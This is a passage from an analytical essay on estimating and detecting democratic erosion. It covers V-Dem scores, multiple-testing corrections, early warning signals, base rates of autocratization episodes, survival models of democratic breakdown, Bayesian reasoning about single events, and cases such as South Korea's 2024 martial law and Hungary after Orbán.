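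Instead of waiting, an operator can look for other evidence about the same year, such as whether a court has struck down the decree or whether the decree has an expiry date. Unlike the score, this evidence can favour one explanation over the other straight away.

### Testing 179 countries at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in about one of every twenty stable countries. V-Dem covers 179 countries, so a yearly test would flag about nine even if none had changed. Testing five indicators in every country would produce about 45 false alarms a year.

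Only four countries had a statistically significant change on the LDI in 2025, which is fewer than nine. This is probably because errors that the experts repeat from one year to the next cancel out when one year's score is subtracted from the other's.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each country must then pass at the 0.028% level, which requires a fall of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.6. With the rough standard error of 0.08 for a yearly change in the American LDI, a fall would have to exceed 0.28. Even the American fall of 0.18 would not pass, so this correction is too strict for a warning system.

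A less strict approach accepts some false flags but limits the share of flags that are false. Suppose that 10 of the 179 countries are declining and the test detects 8 of them. It will also flag about 8 of the other 169, so about half of the flags will be wrong. That may be acceptable for a list of countries to investigate, but not for a list of countries to sanction. Requiring a flag in two consecutive years would cut the expected number of false flags from about 8 to about 0.4 if the errors in the two years were independent, which they probably aren't.

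The correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the analyst chose the country. An analyst who decided in 2024 to monitor the United States has run one test and needs no correction. An analyst who scans the whole table in March and writes about whichever country fell furthest has run 179 tests and needs to correct for all of them.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

All the methods so far detect a break after it has begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier signs. Some systems, such as lakes, can remain in one state for years and then collapse into another. As such a system approaches the tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

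In a simple model of how slower recovery from shocks affects a score, each year's deviation from the normal level is a fraction *φ* of the previous year's deviation, plus new noise with variance *σ*². The score's overall variance is *σ*² / (1 − *φ*²). When *φ* is 0.5, half of a shock is gone within a year, and the variance is about 1.3*σ*². If recovery slows until *φ* is 0.9, the variance is about 5.3*σ*², roughly four times as high. The autocorrelation also rises, because each year's score depends more on the previous year's.

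The analogy with politics has some appeal. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* describes an established social order as a state that resists change. Elites defend their privileges, and people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested in and find it hard to hold opinions that most of their neighbours reject. If these forces weaken, the effects of small shocks should last longer.

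Applications to modern democracies are few and indirect. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, studied American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 and detected a single irreversible shift, in 1991, preceded by critical slowing down, but it was a shift in party support rather than in institutions. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) models a democracy whose institutions take one to four years to respond to voters. Its politics becomes unstable once opinions change within about 7 to 15 months. The model covers instability within democracies and explicitly excludes a change to autocracy. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) judged that climate protests had probably brought German politics closer to a tipping point, but that only hindsight would show whether it tipped.

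There are good reasons to doubt the warning signs themselves. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) notes that some sudden shifts happen without critical slowing down, and that critical slowing down can occur without a shift. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism behind the classic signs as one of many that can cause tipping. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows a case where variance and autocorrelation fall rather than rise before a shift, so someone who doesn't know the mechanism can't tell which change is the warning. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports that the signs are of limited use even in lakes, which are simpler than states.

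Repeated answers and carried-over election ratings give V-Dem's scores high autocorrelation regardless of what is happening in the country, and a change in the number of experts can alter their variance. With only 20 yearly scores and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The most serious objection concerns how researchers test the warning signs. If they look for rising variance only in countries that collapsed, they may find it even when nothing was pushing those countries towards a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrates the problem by simulating an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions were constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point, but in 266 runs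 it collapsed by chance. In those runs, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapse, and did so much more often than in a random sample of runs.

A population can reach the danger line by chance only through a quick series of losses with little recovery in between. Such a series looks like slowing down because each value is close to the previous one and far from the average, so the signal appeared even in populations that had been stable. Boettiger and Hastings compare taking this signal as evidence of instability to a prosecutor arguing that a man who matches a description must be guilty because few innocent people would match it, when in a large city several innocent people will.

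Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela would be the obvious cases for such a study of democracies, but rising variance before their declines would prove very little. Boettiger and Hastings avoided the false signals in their simulation by fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. They detected no such approach in any of the 266 runs, though they don't claim the method is immune to the problem. Repeated experiments are the safest remedy, but they are impossible with countries. The nearest substitute is to fix the indicator and window length in advance, then apply them to every country and period, including the many in which nothing happened.

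## How often erosion starts and how it ends

A warning system needs an estimate of how common erosion is before it assesses one country's scores. In a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg count 99 autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 64 began in 1994 or later, in 54 countries.

### How often an episode begins

Those counts exaggerate the recent increase, because the world has had far more democracies since the Cold War than before. A rate also needs the number of years in which a democracy could have started to decline. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, supply it for a slightly older version of the data. Between 1900 and 2019 they find 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year) in which a country was a democracy and not already in an episode. An episode began in 96 of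 them:

96 / 4,374 ≈ 2.2% a year, or one democracy in 46

About 2.3 new episodes began each year after 1992, compared with 0.4 a year before, nearly six times as many. But the two periods contain similar numbers of country-years at risk. If each has half, the yearly risk for a single democracy rose from about 1.7% to about 2.7%.

At an average rate of 2.7% a year, a democracy has a 24% chance of starting an erosion episode within ten years, but countries differ widely. Boese and colleagues find that wealth, strong courts and a long democratic history are associated with a lower risk, while coups and earlier episodes are associated with a higher one. More than half of all democracies have had no episode since 1994.

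Episodes of decline last for years, so a democracy is more likely to be in one now than to start one this year. Up to 2019, democracies spent 516 country-years in episodes, about 11% of the total. At the end of 2023, 15 of the world's roughly 90 democracies were in one, or about 17%. Someone assessing an unfamiliar democracy should start from an estimate of 11% to 17%, rather than the 2% chance that an episode starts in a given year.

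### Why the published outcomes seem to conflict

The V-Dem brief reports that democracy broke down in roughly 80% of the episodes that began in democracies. Other work from the same institute seems much more hopeful. It counts U-turns, episodes in which renewed democratization begins within five years of the end of the decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48% of all episodes since 1900 became U-turns. The published version (2025), which adds a year of data, puts the share at 52%, and at 73% for the last 30 years. But *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of recent returns to democracy did not last five years.

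The figures describe different groups of cases.

| Published figure | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | Episodes that began in democracies, since 1900 | Democracy broke down |
| 52% | All 198 episodes, 1900–2023, whatever the regime | U-turn |
| 48% | All episodes, 1900–2022, whatever the regime | U-turn |
| 46% | Episodes that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | Breakdown, then U-turn |
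| Nearly 90% | 21 returns to democracy since 1994 | Level of democracy not kept for five years |

The 52% comes from 102 U-turns in 198 episodes (Nord 2025, slides). Many of these U-turns began in autocracies that became harsher and then eased. In the 2024 paper, only 44 of the 98 U-turns began in democracies, and in 39 of those 44, democracy broke down before it returned. Breakdown and U-turn rates can both be high because many episodes count towards both.

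The brief's figures allow a rough account of the 99 episodes that began in democracies. Fifteen were still unresolved in 2023, which leaves 84.

| Outcome | Episodes | Share of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 9 | 11% |
| Democracy broke down and recovered in a U-turn | about 39 | 46% |
| Democracy broke down with no U-turn | about 36 | 43% |

This puts the breakdown rate at 89%. The "roughly 80%" comes from Boese and colleagues, who found 19 survivors among 84 finished episodes, a breakdown rate of 77%. Nord and Lindberg don't explain why the number of survivors fell from 19 to 9, though V-Dem's yearly revision of old scores may account for part of the drop. The last row also includes countries that later became democracies again, such as Ghana, where the army took power at the end of 1981 and democratization began in 1992, too late to count as a U-turn.

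Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues call the 48% "false positives", meaning that these episodes did not produce a stable authoritarian regime. The figure is not a false-alarm rate, because in almost every one of these episodes that began in a democracy, the harm a warning system is meant to prevent did occur, though it later ended. For example, Bianchi and colleagues list the Netherlands from 1940 to 1949 among the U-turns, and a warning about Dutch democracy in 1940 would have been correct.

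### Whether recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues consider only turnarounds that returned a country to democracy, 19 before 1994 and 21 after. A recovery passes their test if the country's EDI drops by no more than 0.05 in the next five years. Of the 21 later cases, only Mali and Malawi passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

The 90% figure is uncertain, partly because five of the 21 recoveries finished in 2022, the last year of the data, too late to tell whether they would last. Without them, 14 of 16 failed, or 88%. Some of those 14 may also have too short a record, since any recovery completed after 2017 has less than five years of later data. The percentages in the accepted version of the essay also don't match its counts. It gives 10.5% for the two successes, which is 2 of 19 rather than 2 of 21. Finally, a recovery counts as failed after a fall of just over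 0.05, about half of what V-Dem requires for an episode, so "not sustained" can mean a modest decline rather than a second breakdown.

Even so, recent recoveries look fragile. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to the laws and loyal officials that an authoritarian government leaves behind, and to the temptation for its successors to keep the extra powers. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and gave the job to the former president he had defeated. Zambia was one of the V-Dem brief's examples of recovery in January 2025. By the 2026 report, Zambia had become an autocracy again, and Nord and colleagues cited it as an example of how fragile U-turns can be.

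### Episodes that have not ended

Statisticians call a case censored when the study ends before its outcome is known. The V-Dem brief reports that since 1994 democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes with a known outcome, or 84%. Another 15 were unresolved. The final share for all 64 depends on what happens to those 15:

- if all 15 survive, 41 / 64 = 64%
- if all 15 break down, 56 / 64 = 88%

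The 84% is near the top of this range partly because of how the brief treats open episodes. In 2023, 28 declines that had begun in democracies were still going on. The brief counts the 13 in which democracy had already broken down but leaves out the 15 in which it had survived so far. This raises the rate, because breakdowns are counted as they happen but survivals only after the decline ends. Without the open episodes, the rate is 78% (28 breakdowns in 36 finished episodes).

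Censoring inflates the U-turn figures too. Even if all 102 U-turns happened in the last 30 years, a share of 73% would imply about 140 episodes, of which 38 were not U-turns. But 42 countries were still autocratizing at the end of 2023, so the 73% must exclude at least some ongoing episodes. If it excludes all of them, the share with them included would be at most 56%. Quick recoveries also enter the records sooner than long declines, so a recent period will look more hopeful at first than it turns out to be.

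The brief's advice to act early has a related problem. In successful recoveries the decline stopped after four years on average, and no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has regained its former level after declining for more than a decade. Nord and Lindberg conclude that resistance in the first electoral cycle is critical. They may well be right, but countries with strong courts and a united opposition would also tend to stop a decline quickly, and the countries still declining after ten years are the ones where nothing worked. The pattern would therefore appear even if timing made no difference.

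Survival can also be temporary. Mali came through a crisis over its 1997 elections but lost its democracy in a coup in 2012. The V-Dem brief named the United States, Brazil and Poland as democracies that had recently avoided breakdown, but a year later the United States was in a new episode of erosion.

### Which declines enter the count

A high breakdown rate among weak democracies is partly a result of their starting close to the line between democracy and autocracy, which is about 0.5 on the EDI. If two hypothetical democracies scoring 0.56 and 0.86 each lose 0.10, just enough for an episode, the weaker one falls to 0.46 and has already broken down when its episode is confirmed. The stronger one falls to 0.76 and would have to lose another 0.26 to reach the line.

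V-Dem's episode rule also excludes declines that stopped early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 democracies lose 0.05. Sixty stabilise, 40 go on to lose 0.10, and 32 of those break down. The breakdown rate is 80% among episodes but 32% among all 100 countries that lost 0.05. An operator giving early warning can't yet tell which 40 of the 100 will continue to decline, so 32% is the relevant figure.

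The choice of cases changes the estimated breakdown rate even when researchers use the same scores. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) lists 24 backsliding democracies, chosen mainly because their liberal democracy scores fell significantly from a peak. Twelve became electoral autocracies by V-Dem's classification, a breakdown rate of 50%.

### Treisman's estimate for rich, old democracies

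Another way to estimate the risk is to ask what kinds of democracy fail, whether or not a decline is under way. The political scientist Daniel Treisman did this with survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The models estimate the hazard, the chance that a democracy breaks down this year given that it has lasted until now. In Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, the hazard has a form known as the Weibull:

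*h*(*t*) = *p* *t*ᵖ⁻¹ × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *t* is the age of the democracy, and *p* determines whether the hazard rises or falls with age. The *x*'s are traits of the country, such as income, economic growth and past breakdowns, and each *b* measures how strongly its trait is related to the hazard. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*₁), a factor called the hazard ratio.

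In the version of Treisman's model based on Polity scores, the hazard ratio for the logarithm of income per person is 0.54, so doubling a country's income cuts its yearly risk of breakdown by about a third. Each past breakdown multiplies the risk by more than four, and each extra percentage point of growth lowers it by 8%. Treisman ran the model with five measures of democracy. Higher income and longer democratic experience went with a lower risk in all five, significantly so in four.

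The table gives four of the resulting estimates for the United States, based on the latest data Treisman had. The last column assumes a constant hazard.

| Measure | Event | Yearly hazard | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Falls below the line for democracy | 0.0004 | 0.8% |
| V-Dem | Becomes an autocracy | 0.0007 | 1.4% |
| Freedom House | Loses the label "free" | 0.006 | 11% |
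| Lexical Index | No longer an electoral democracy | 0.0000002 | 0.0004% |

(The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records whether a country meets a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as competitive elections with universal suffrage.)

On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to break down than the United States in 2018. Treisman calculates that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup.

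The four estimates differ by a factor of up to 30,000, and Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. Extrapolation is a bigger problem. Except through foreign occupation, no democracy has failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years, and American income per person was $55,000 in 2018. The data include no failure in a country like this, so the model's estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Even 1,000 country-years without a breakdown would only rule out a hazard above about 0.3% a year (at 95% confidence), which is seven times the Polity estimate.

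Treisman gave different limits, $22,000 and 65 years, in an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site. The limits also depend on which cases count. Polity classed the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, but Treisman left that case out because the classification broke with Polity's own coding practice.

The model also uses no information about what a government does, so its estimate for a given year would be the same whether the president obeyed the courts or ignored them. This makes it reasonable for setting a base rate but poor for monitoring a particular government. On V-Dem's measure, a simple version predicted 19 breakdowns for 2000 to 2018 and 40 happened, though it came close on the other three measures.

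Boese and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the low estimate applies to a country already in decline. They model the start of an episode and its outcome separately, and find that higher income is associated with a lower risk of an episode starting but has no significant link to whether democracy then survives. If wealth protects democracies mainly by preventing declines, it may protect them much less once a decline has begun. The evidence is thin, because the second stage has only 352 country-years and rich countries rarely enter it, so the model could miss a link that matters. Strong courts, by contrast, are associated with a lower risk at both stages.

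### The debate between Brownlee, Miao and Mounk

In *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao reach a conclusion close to Treisman's with different data and a simpler model. They analyse 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019 and estimate the chance that an average electoral democracy of the early 21st century lasts 20 years, given its income per person apart from oil and similar revenue. The last column gives this as a yearly risk.

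| Income per person | Chance of lasting 20 years | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | just over a third | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

These risks fall almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, and the line reaches zero at about $22,000. So the model can be used to show that wealth protects democracies, but not to estimate how much risk remains for a country as rich as the United States.

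Brownlee and Miao also find that breakdown has not become more common since 2000. The yearly chance of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the chance of a takeover by an elected leader rose by 0.6.

Their more controversial claim is that backsliding rarely leads to breakdown. They count 30 periods of democracy with backsliding between 2000 and 2019, defining backsliding as a net fall of 0.1 on the EDI. Only eight of these (27%) ended in breakdown, a rate far below V-Dem's figure for a fall of the same size.

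| Count | Cases | Share that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, known outcomes since 1994 | 49 | 84% |
| V-Dem, finished episodes only | 36 | 78% |
| Kaufman | 24 | 50% |
| Brownlee and Miao | 30 | 27% |

Several of Brownlee and Miao's choices lower their figure. They take breakdowns from the Lexical Index, which classifies countries as autocracies later than V-Dem does. They count only backsliding that came before the breakdown, so a coup in a stable democracy is a breakdown without backsliding, whereas V-Dem counts it as an episode that ended in breakdown. Twenty of their 28 breakdowns had no backsliding beforehand. They also count unfinished declines as survivals.

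In *The Danger Is Real*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2022) argues that Brownlee and Miao were premature to class Hungary and the United States as survivors, because neither country's troubles were over. On this view, they assumed the good outcome they then offered as evidence. Mounk accepts that affluence is a powerful predictor of stability and that backsliding need not end in breakdown, but adds that backsliding does serious harm even when democracy survives.

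Mounk is right about the classification, but correcting it raises the share of democracies that broke down only moderately. The reply lists Brazil, Hungary, India, the Philippines, Poland and the United States as doubtful survivors. Kaufman reports that Hungary, India and the Philippines have since become electoral autocracies by V-Dem's classification. Counting those three as breakdowns raises the share from 8 of 30 (27%) to 11 of 30 (37%). Brazil and Poland voted their leaders out, so Brownlee and Miao look right about them so far.

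Another reply, *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”* (2022), objects that Brownlee and Miao don't draw a sharp enough line between backsliding and breakdown. In their rebuttal, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao point out that the critics generally agree with them about the durability of wealthy democracies, and maintain that the objections leave their basic conclusions standing. Kaufman writes that this line of argument is "not wrong, but it is incomplete". That seems fair, because the argument covers the risk of losing democracy altogether, but not the risk of losing many of the checks on power while remaining a democracy.

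### The United States after 2025

The American EDI of 0.74 is far above the threshold for autocracy, so the steep decline in 2025 was not a breakdown. It does not contradict Treisman's estimate of breakdown or Brownlee and Miao's finding about wealth, because neither model was designed to predict steep declines.

However, one of Treisman's five models estimated the chance of losing V-Dem's status as a liberal democracy, which the United States lost for 2025. Treisman had concluded that the American hazard in recent years was extremely low on every measure. V-Dem's experts may have been too harsh, and a single unlikely event can't refute a model. But Polity also downgraded the United States in 2020, which makes two supposedly very rare events in six years. Each is open to dispute, but together they are a reason to trust the very low estimates less.

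The new episode also supports Mounk's point that the American case was still open, but it doesn't show that breakdown is likely. It wouldn't make sense to apply the breakdown rate of 78% to 88% to the United States, because many of the countries behind that rate started much closer to breakdown.

The best comparison would be with other rich, old democracies in the middle of an episode, but there have been hardly any. Kaufman's list has only two clearly rich countries, South Korea from 2008 and the United States from 2016, and both avoided breakdown. This is weak reassurance, because both would avoid breakdown a quarter of the time even if each had a 50% chance of it. Italy and the United Kingdom are now also in episodes, but their outcomes may not be known for years.

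## What a single event can show

Base rates describe whole classes of countries, but people usually start to worry because of something that happened in one of them. A president dismisses a judge, say, or a losing candidate refuses to concede. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which one such event should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 2% becomes odds of 1 to 49:

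odds after the event = odds before it × P(event | erosion) / P(event | no erosion)

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the event is if erosion is under way than if it is not.

Suppose that a certain kind of attack on the courts happens in 60% of the country-years in which erosion begins and in 10% of all others. Both figures are invented, and their ratio is 6. The starting probability is 2%, roughly the share of country-years in which a democracy has entered a new episode of erosion.

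| Evidence | Odds of erosion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The event doesn't happen | 4 to 441 | 0.9% |
| One event | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| Two independent events | 36 to 49 | 42% |
| Two events, the second with a ratio of only 1.5 | 9 to 49 | 16% |

Counting cases in a hypothetical 1,000 country-years shows where the 11% comes from. Erosion begins in 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 contain the event. The event also occurs in 98 of the other 980. So 110 country-years contain the event, and erosion begins in 12 of them, or about 11%.

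The 42% assumes that, in both groups of countries, the first event doesn't make the second more likely. Political events are rarely independent in this way. A government that dismisses one judge often dismisses another in the same month for the same reason. If the second event follows the first in 90% of eroding country-years and 60% of the others, its ratio is only 1.5, and the probability of erosion rises from 11% to 16%.

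The 2% is the starting probability that erosion begins this year. If the observer wants to know whether a democracy is already in an episode of erosion, a better starting probability is 11% to 17%, and an event with a ratio of 6 raises that to between 43% and 55%.

### The warning-signs fallacy

Most failed democracies showed some sign beforehand, such as timid party leaders or deep polarization. Treisman, in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, calls it the "warning-signs fallacy" to conclude from this that a country with the sign will probably fail. Like the prosecutor's mistake, the fallacy confuses how often collapses had the sign with how often the sign leads to collapse. Most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer, even though the cough is common among people who do. In the invented example, the fallacy would be to read the 60% as the probability of erosion,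 which is actually 11%.

Treisman's political example is Hitler's rise. Spineless elites helped him into power, so people are alarmed to see spineless elites today, although such elites are far more common than genocidal dictators. Treisman adds that vivid scenarios come to mind more easily than the muddle of normal politics, and that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. Treisman presents no evidence that these hypothesized biases cause the current alarm.

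Research on narrowly avoided breakdowns can invite the same mistake. In *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024) studied democratic near misses, in which a country's institutions deteriorated without a full slide into authoritarianism and at least partly recovered within a few years. They found political elites violating democratic norms in every case, including Spain in 1981 and South Korea in 2017. But they looked only at countries that had come close to disaster, so their study can't show how often politicians violate norms without a crisis following. In Treisman's judgment, there is little evidence linking eroded elite norms to past democratic failures.

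Abels and colleagues have a good reason not to dismiss small violations. They compare a democracy to a nuclear plant with several layers of protection, where layers can fail without visible harm until the last one does. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers had found damage to the seals that later failed, but carried on because earlier flights had survived. A violation that caused no harm is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

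### Rare and severe acts

The fallacy is most misleading when the signs are common. If an act almost never happens in healthy democracies, its likelihood ratio can be high enough to overcome a low base rate. Suppose a government sends soldiers into parliament in 10% of eroding country-years and 0.05% of others. The likelihood ratio is 200, so a single event raises the probability of erosion from 2% to about 80%. Treisman accepts that severity matters, noting that ISIS and a gang of weekend warriors are both armed militias but not equally dangerous.

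High ratios are hard to measure, though, because the event is rare. If researchers searched 1,000 stable country-years and found no soldiers in parliament, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The ratio could then be as low as 33, which gives a probability of 40%, so the evidence would be strong but far from conclusive.

Some severe acts are also the harm itself, such as a successful coup, which ends a democracy rather than predicting its end. The useful cases for prediction are severe acts that fail, after which a democracy may survive or erode further. Spain's coup attempt failed in 1981, and the country remained a democracy. Turkey's failed in July 2016, and Erdoğan used it to justify a sweeping crackdown. Within two years, as *Why Democracies Survive* recounts, he had turned a largely ceremonial presidency into a powerful one. Turkey's democracy had already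 been eroding for years before the coup attempt, so its odds of surviving were much worse than Spain's.

Even a very high ratio can leave breakdown unlikely in a rich, old democracy. In Good Authority, Treisman estimated the American risk of breakdown at less than 1 in 3,000 a year by 2016. From that starting point, an event with a ratio of 200 raises the risk to about 6%. An observer could reasonably be almost sure that erosion had begun and still think breakdown unlikely.

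### Getting the ratios from event data

Ideally, the two percentages would come from a record of real events instead of being invented. The largest such record is the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED), whose fifth version contains 5,522 events (Gottlieb, Blair and colleagues 2022, *DEED ACE Codebook v5*). Coders read Freedom House's annual reports and case studies that university students have written to a standard template, then record the events they find as dated entries, each with a category and a source.

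The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* sorts the entries into four types:

- Precursors often come before erosion. Examples are weakening the judiciary, vote fraud, rejecting election results and a refugee crisis.
- Symptoms are erosion itself, such as a reduction in judicial independence, media repression or the relaxation of term limits.
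- Resistance works against erosion that has already begun, as when a court or legislature checks the executive, or citizens protest.
- Destabilizing events weaken an autocratic government, for example through infighting among its elites.

To get a ratio, a researcher would divide the share of eroding country-years that contain a given precursor by the share of stable country-years that contain it. DEED can supply only the first share. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Case selection*, students choose from a list of countries whose LDI has fallen sufficiently since 2000, so the dataset has no stable countries to compare with. The missing share strongly affects the result. If attacks on the courts occur in 5% of stable country-years instead of 10%, the probability of erosion after one event is 20%. If they occur in 20%, it is 6%.

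The consortium could fill this gap by applying the same codebook to a random sample of Freedom House's reports on stable democracies, ideally with coders who don't know the scores. Several precursors, such as weak parties, lower turnout and economic shocks, are so common everywhere that their ratios would probably be close to 1. Symptoms would have far higher ratios, but by definition they appear only after erosion has started.

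The dataset has had other uses. Baron and colleagues use it to explain why measures give different results for Turkey and Brazil. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) adds new categories for dictatorships that are tightening their control.

### Why a count needs a comparison

Event counts can look impressive even when no ratio accompanies them. The Trump Action Tracker, led by the British professor Christina Pagel, lists actions by Donald Trump and his administration that resemble those of authoritarian governments. Nord and colleagues cite its total of 2,651 entries as supporting evidence, including 704 for directly undermining democracy and 689 for suppressing dissent.

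We can't tell from that number how unusual the administration is. The Trump Action Tracker began in January 2025, so nobody has applied its criteria to Joe Biden, Barack Obama or Trump's own first term. The 2,651 entries would be strong evidence that the administration is unusual if the same method had found 100 in a comparable period under an earlier president, but weak evidence if it had found 2,000. The list includes statements and plans as well as actions, and its running total can only rise.

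The entries are also not independent pieces of evidence, because many come from the same few decisions. If each entry were only 1% more likely under erosion than without it, treating all 2,651 as independent would multiply the odds of erosion by nearly 300 billion, which is absurd. The categories overlap too, as Pagel acknowledges in *Allocation of Domains*. About half of the actions fall under at least two headings, and choosing the headings always involves some subjectivity.

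A simpler count can be more informative if it covers earlier presidents. The American Presidency Project's *Donald Trump-II* counts the orders, memoranda and substantive proclamations that presidents signed on their first day after a change of party. From Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Trump in 2017, none signed more than one. Biden signed 14 in 2021, and Trump signed 41 in 2025. The increase is a real departure from past practice, but it began with Biden, and signing many orders isn't necessarily an attack on democracy.

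Protect Democracy's *Threat Tracker* rates whether the use and effectiveness of seven authoritarian tactics are growing or shrinking. Because the rating can improve as well as worsen, the tracker is a better alarm than a running total, although it still relies on its operators' judgement.

### Five questions to ask about an event

Until someone measures the ratios, an observer has to estimate them by judgment. The following questions help because the answers should differ between lasting erosion and a passing shock.

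- **Does it change rules or only conduct?** A new law stays in force after the government that passed it has gone, while bad conduct usually needs somebody to keep doing it.
- **Who can reverse it?** Any later president can revoke an executive order, as Pew Research Center (2025) notes. A constitutional clause may need a two-thirds majority, and a dissolved agency may take years to rebuild.
- **Did the checks respond?** The same act can have opposite results. In an interview with Gultasli, in *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman recalls that Vladimir Putin had a satirical puppet show taken off Russian television in the early 2000s. When Trump's officials put pressure on the broadcaster of the American comedian Jimmy Kimmel, he was back on air after about a week.
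- **Did it happen again?** Repetition counts most after a court or legislature has objected, because a leader who was only testing the limits would probably stop there.
- **Do independent indicators move too?** A fall in expert ratings adds little if the experts lowered them because of the event itself, so countable indicators matter more here.

The cases below can illustrate these questions but not validate them. Their outcomes are already known, at least in part, so questions chosen today will seem to fit them. A proper test would need many countries, including those where alarming events had no lasting effect.

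| Case | Rules or conduct | Who could reverse it | Did the checks respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Emergency decree | A majority in parliament | Yes, within hours |
| Hungary, from 2010 | New constitution and laws | Two thirds of parliament | Weakly, as the new rules limited them |
| Poland, from 2015 | Ordinary laws and appointments | A new majority, unless the president vetoed it | Yes, but the government ignored some rulings |
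| United States, 6 January 2021 | Conduct | No rule to reverse | Yes |
| United States, 2025 | Mostly orders and conduct | Mostly a later president | Courts often, Congress rarely |

### South Korea's martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members who got inside voted 190 to 0 to end it, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

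For a few hours, this was about as strong as evidence from a single event gets, because healthy democracies almost never send troops to stop a parliament from voting. By the next morning, observers also knew that the parliament had voted anyway and that the president had obeyed. They didn't yet know whether the court would remove him or whether he would try again.

V-Dem's yearly classification gave some warning of the martial law in South Korea, listing the country as autocratizing nine months earlier, in March 2024. But the list included 42 countries, so being on it did not indicate that soldiers would soon enter parliament. South Korea was still on the list in March 2025. A year later, Nord and colleagues had it on the Watchlist as a potential democratizer, closer to the threshold than any other country.

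Abels and colleagues also count the Korean crisis of 2017, when the court removed President Park Geun-hye, as a near miss. The country's checks worked both times, but presidents have tested them twice in eight years.

### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. In 2011 it passed a new constitution with its own votes, along with "cardinal laws" that only another two-thirds majority could change. By early 2012 an observer could see that the government was changing rules, that ordinary election winners couldn't undo them, and that the changes kept coming. Those were good grounds for expecting the decline to last, even though the scores had so far fallen much less than they eventually would. Asking about independent indicators would have given the wrong answer, though, because the countable facts about Hungary never deteriorated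 as the scores did.

Nobody could have known in 2012 how long Orbán's rule would last. It ended after sixteen years, in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory*, 2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026) gives Tisza 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, on a turnout of 79%. Changing the constitution takes two thirds of the seats, or 133, so with nine fewer seats Magyar would have governed without being able to change it.

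His actions since then are hard to classify. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes him dismantling Orbán's system with that system's own powers and driving Orbán's loyalists from office, up to the head of state. *Breaking the Spell* reports changes to the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, some of them controversial. A coder who saw only the events might classify several as purges or attacks on the courts, though they may be meant to restore independence. The same kind of act has a much lower likelihood ratio in a country recovering from capture, so a system that scores events by type alone will produce false alarms there.

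But good intentions don't guarantee lasting reform. *Hungary After Orbán* (de Kergolay, 2026) proposes a sensible test: whether the new government builds a system that no leader can capture again. Tisza has promised a new constitution, with citizen participation and a final referendum. Orbán remains a contender, since Fidesz re-elected him as its leader in June (Executive Digest, *Viktor Orbán reeleito presidente do Fidesz após derrota nas eleições de abril*, 2026).

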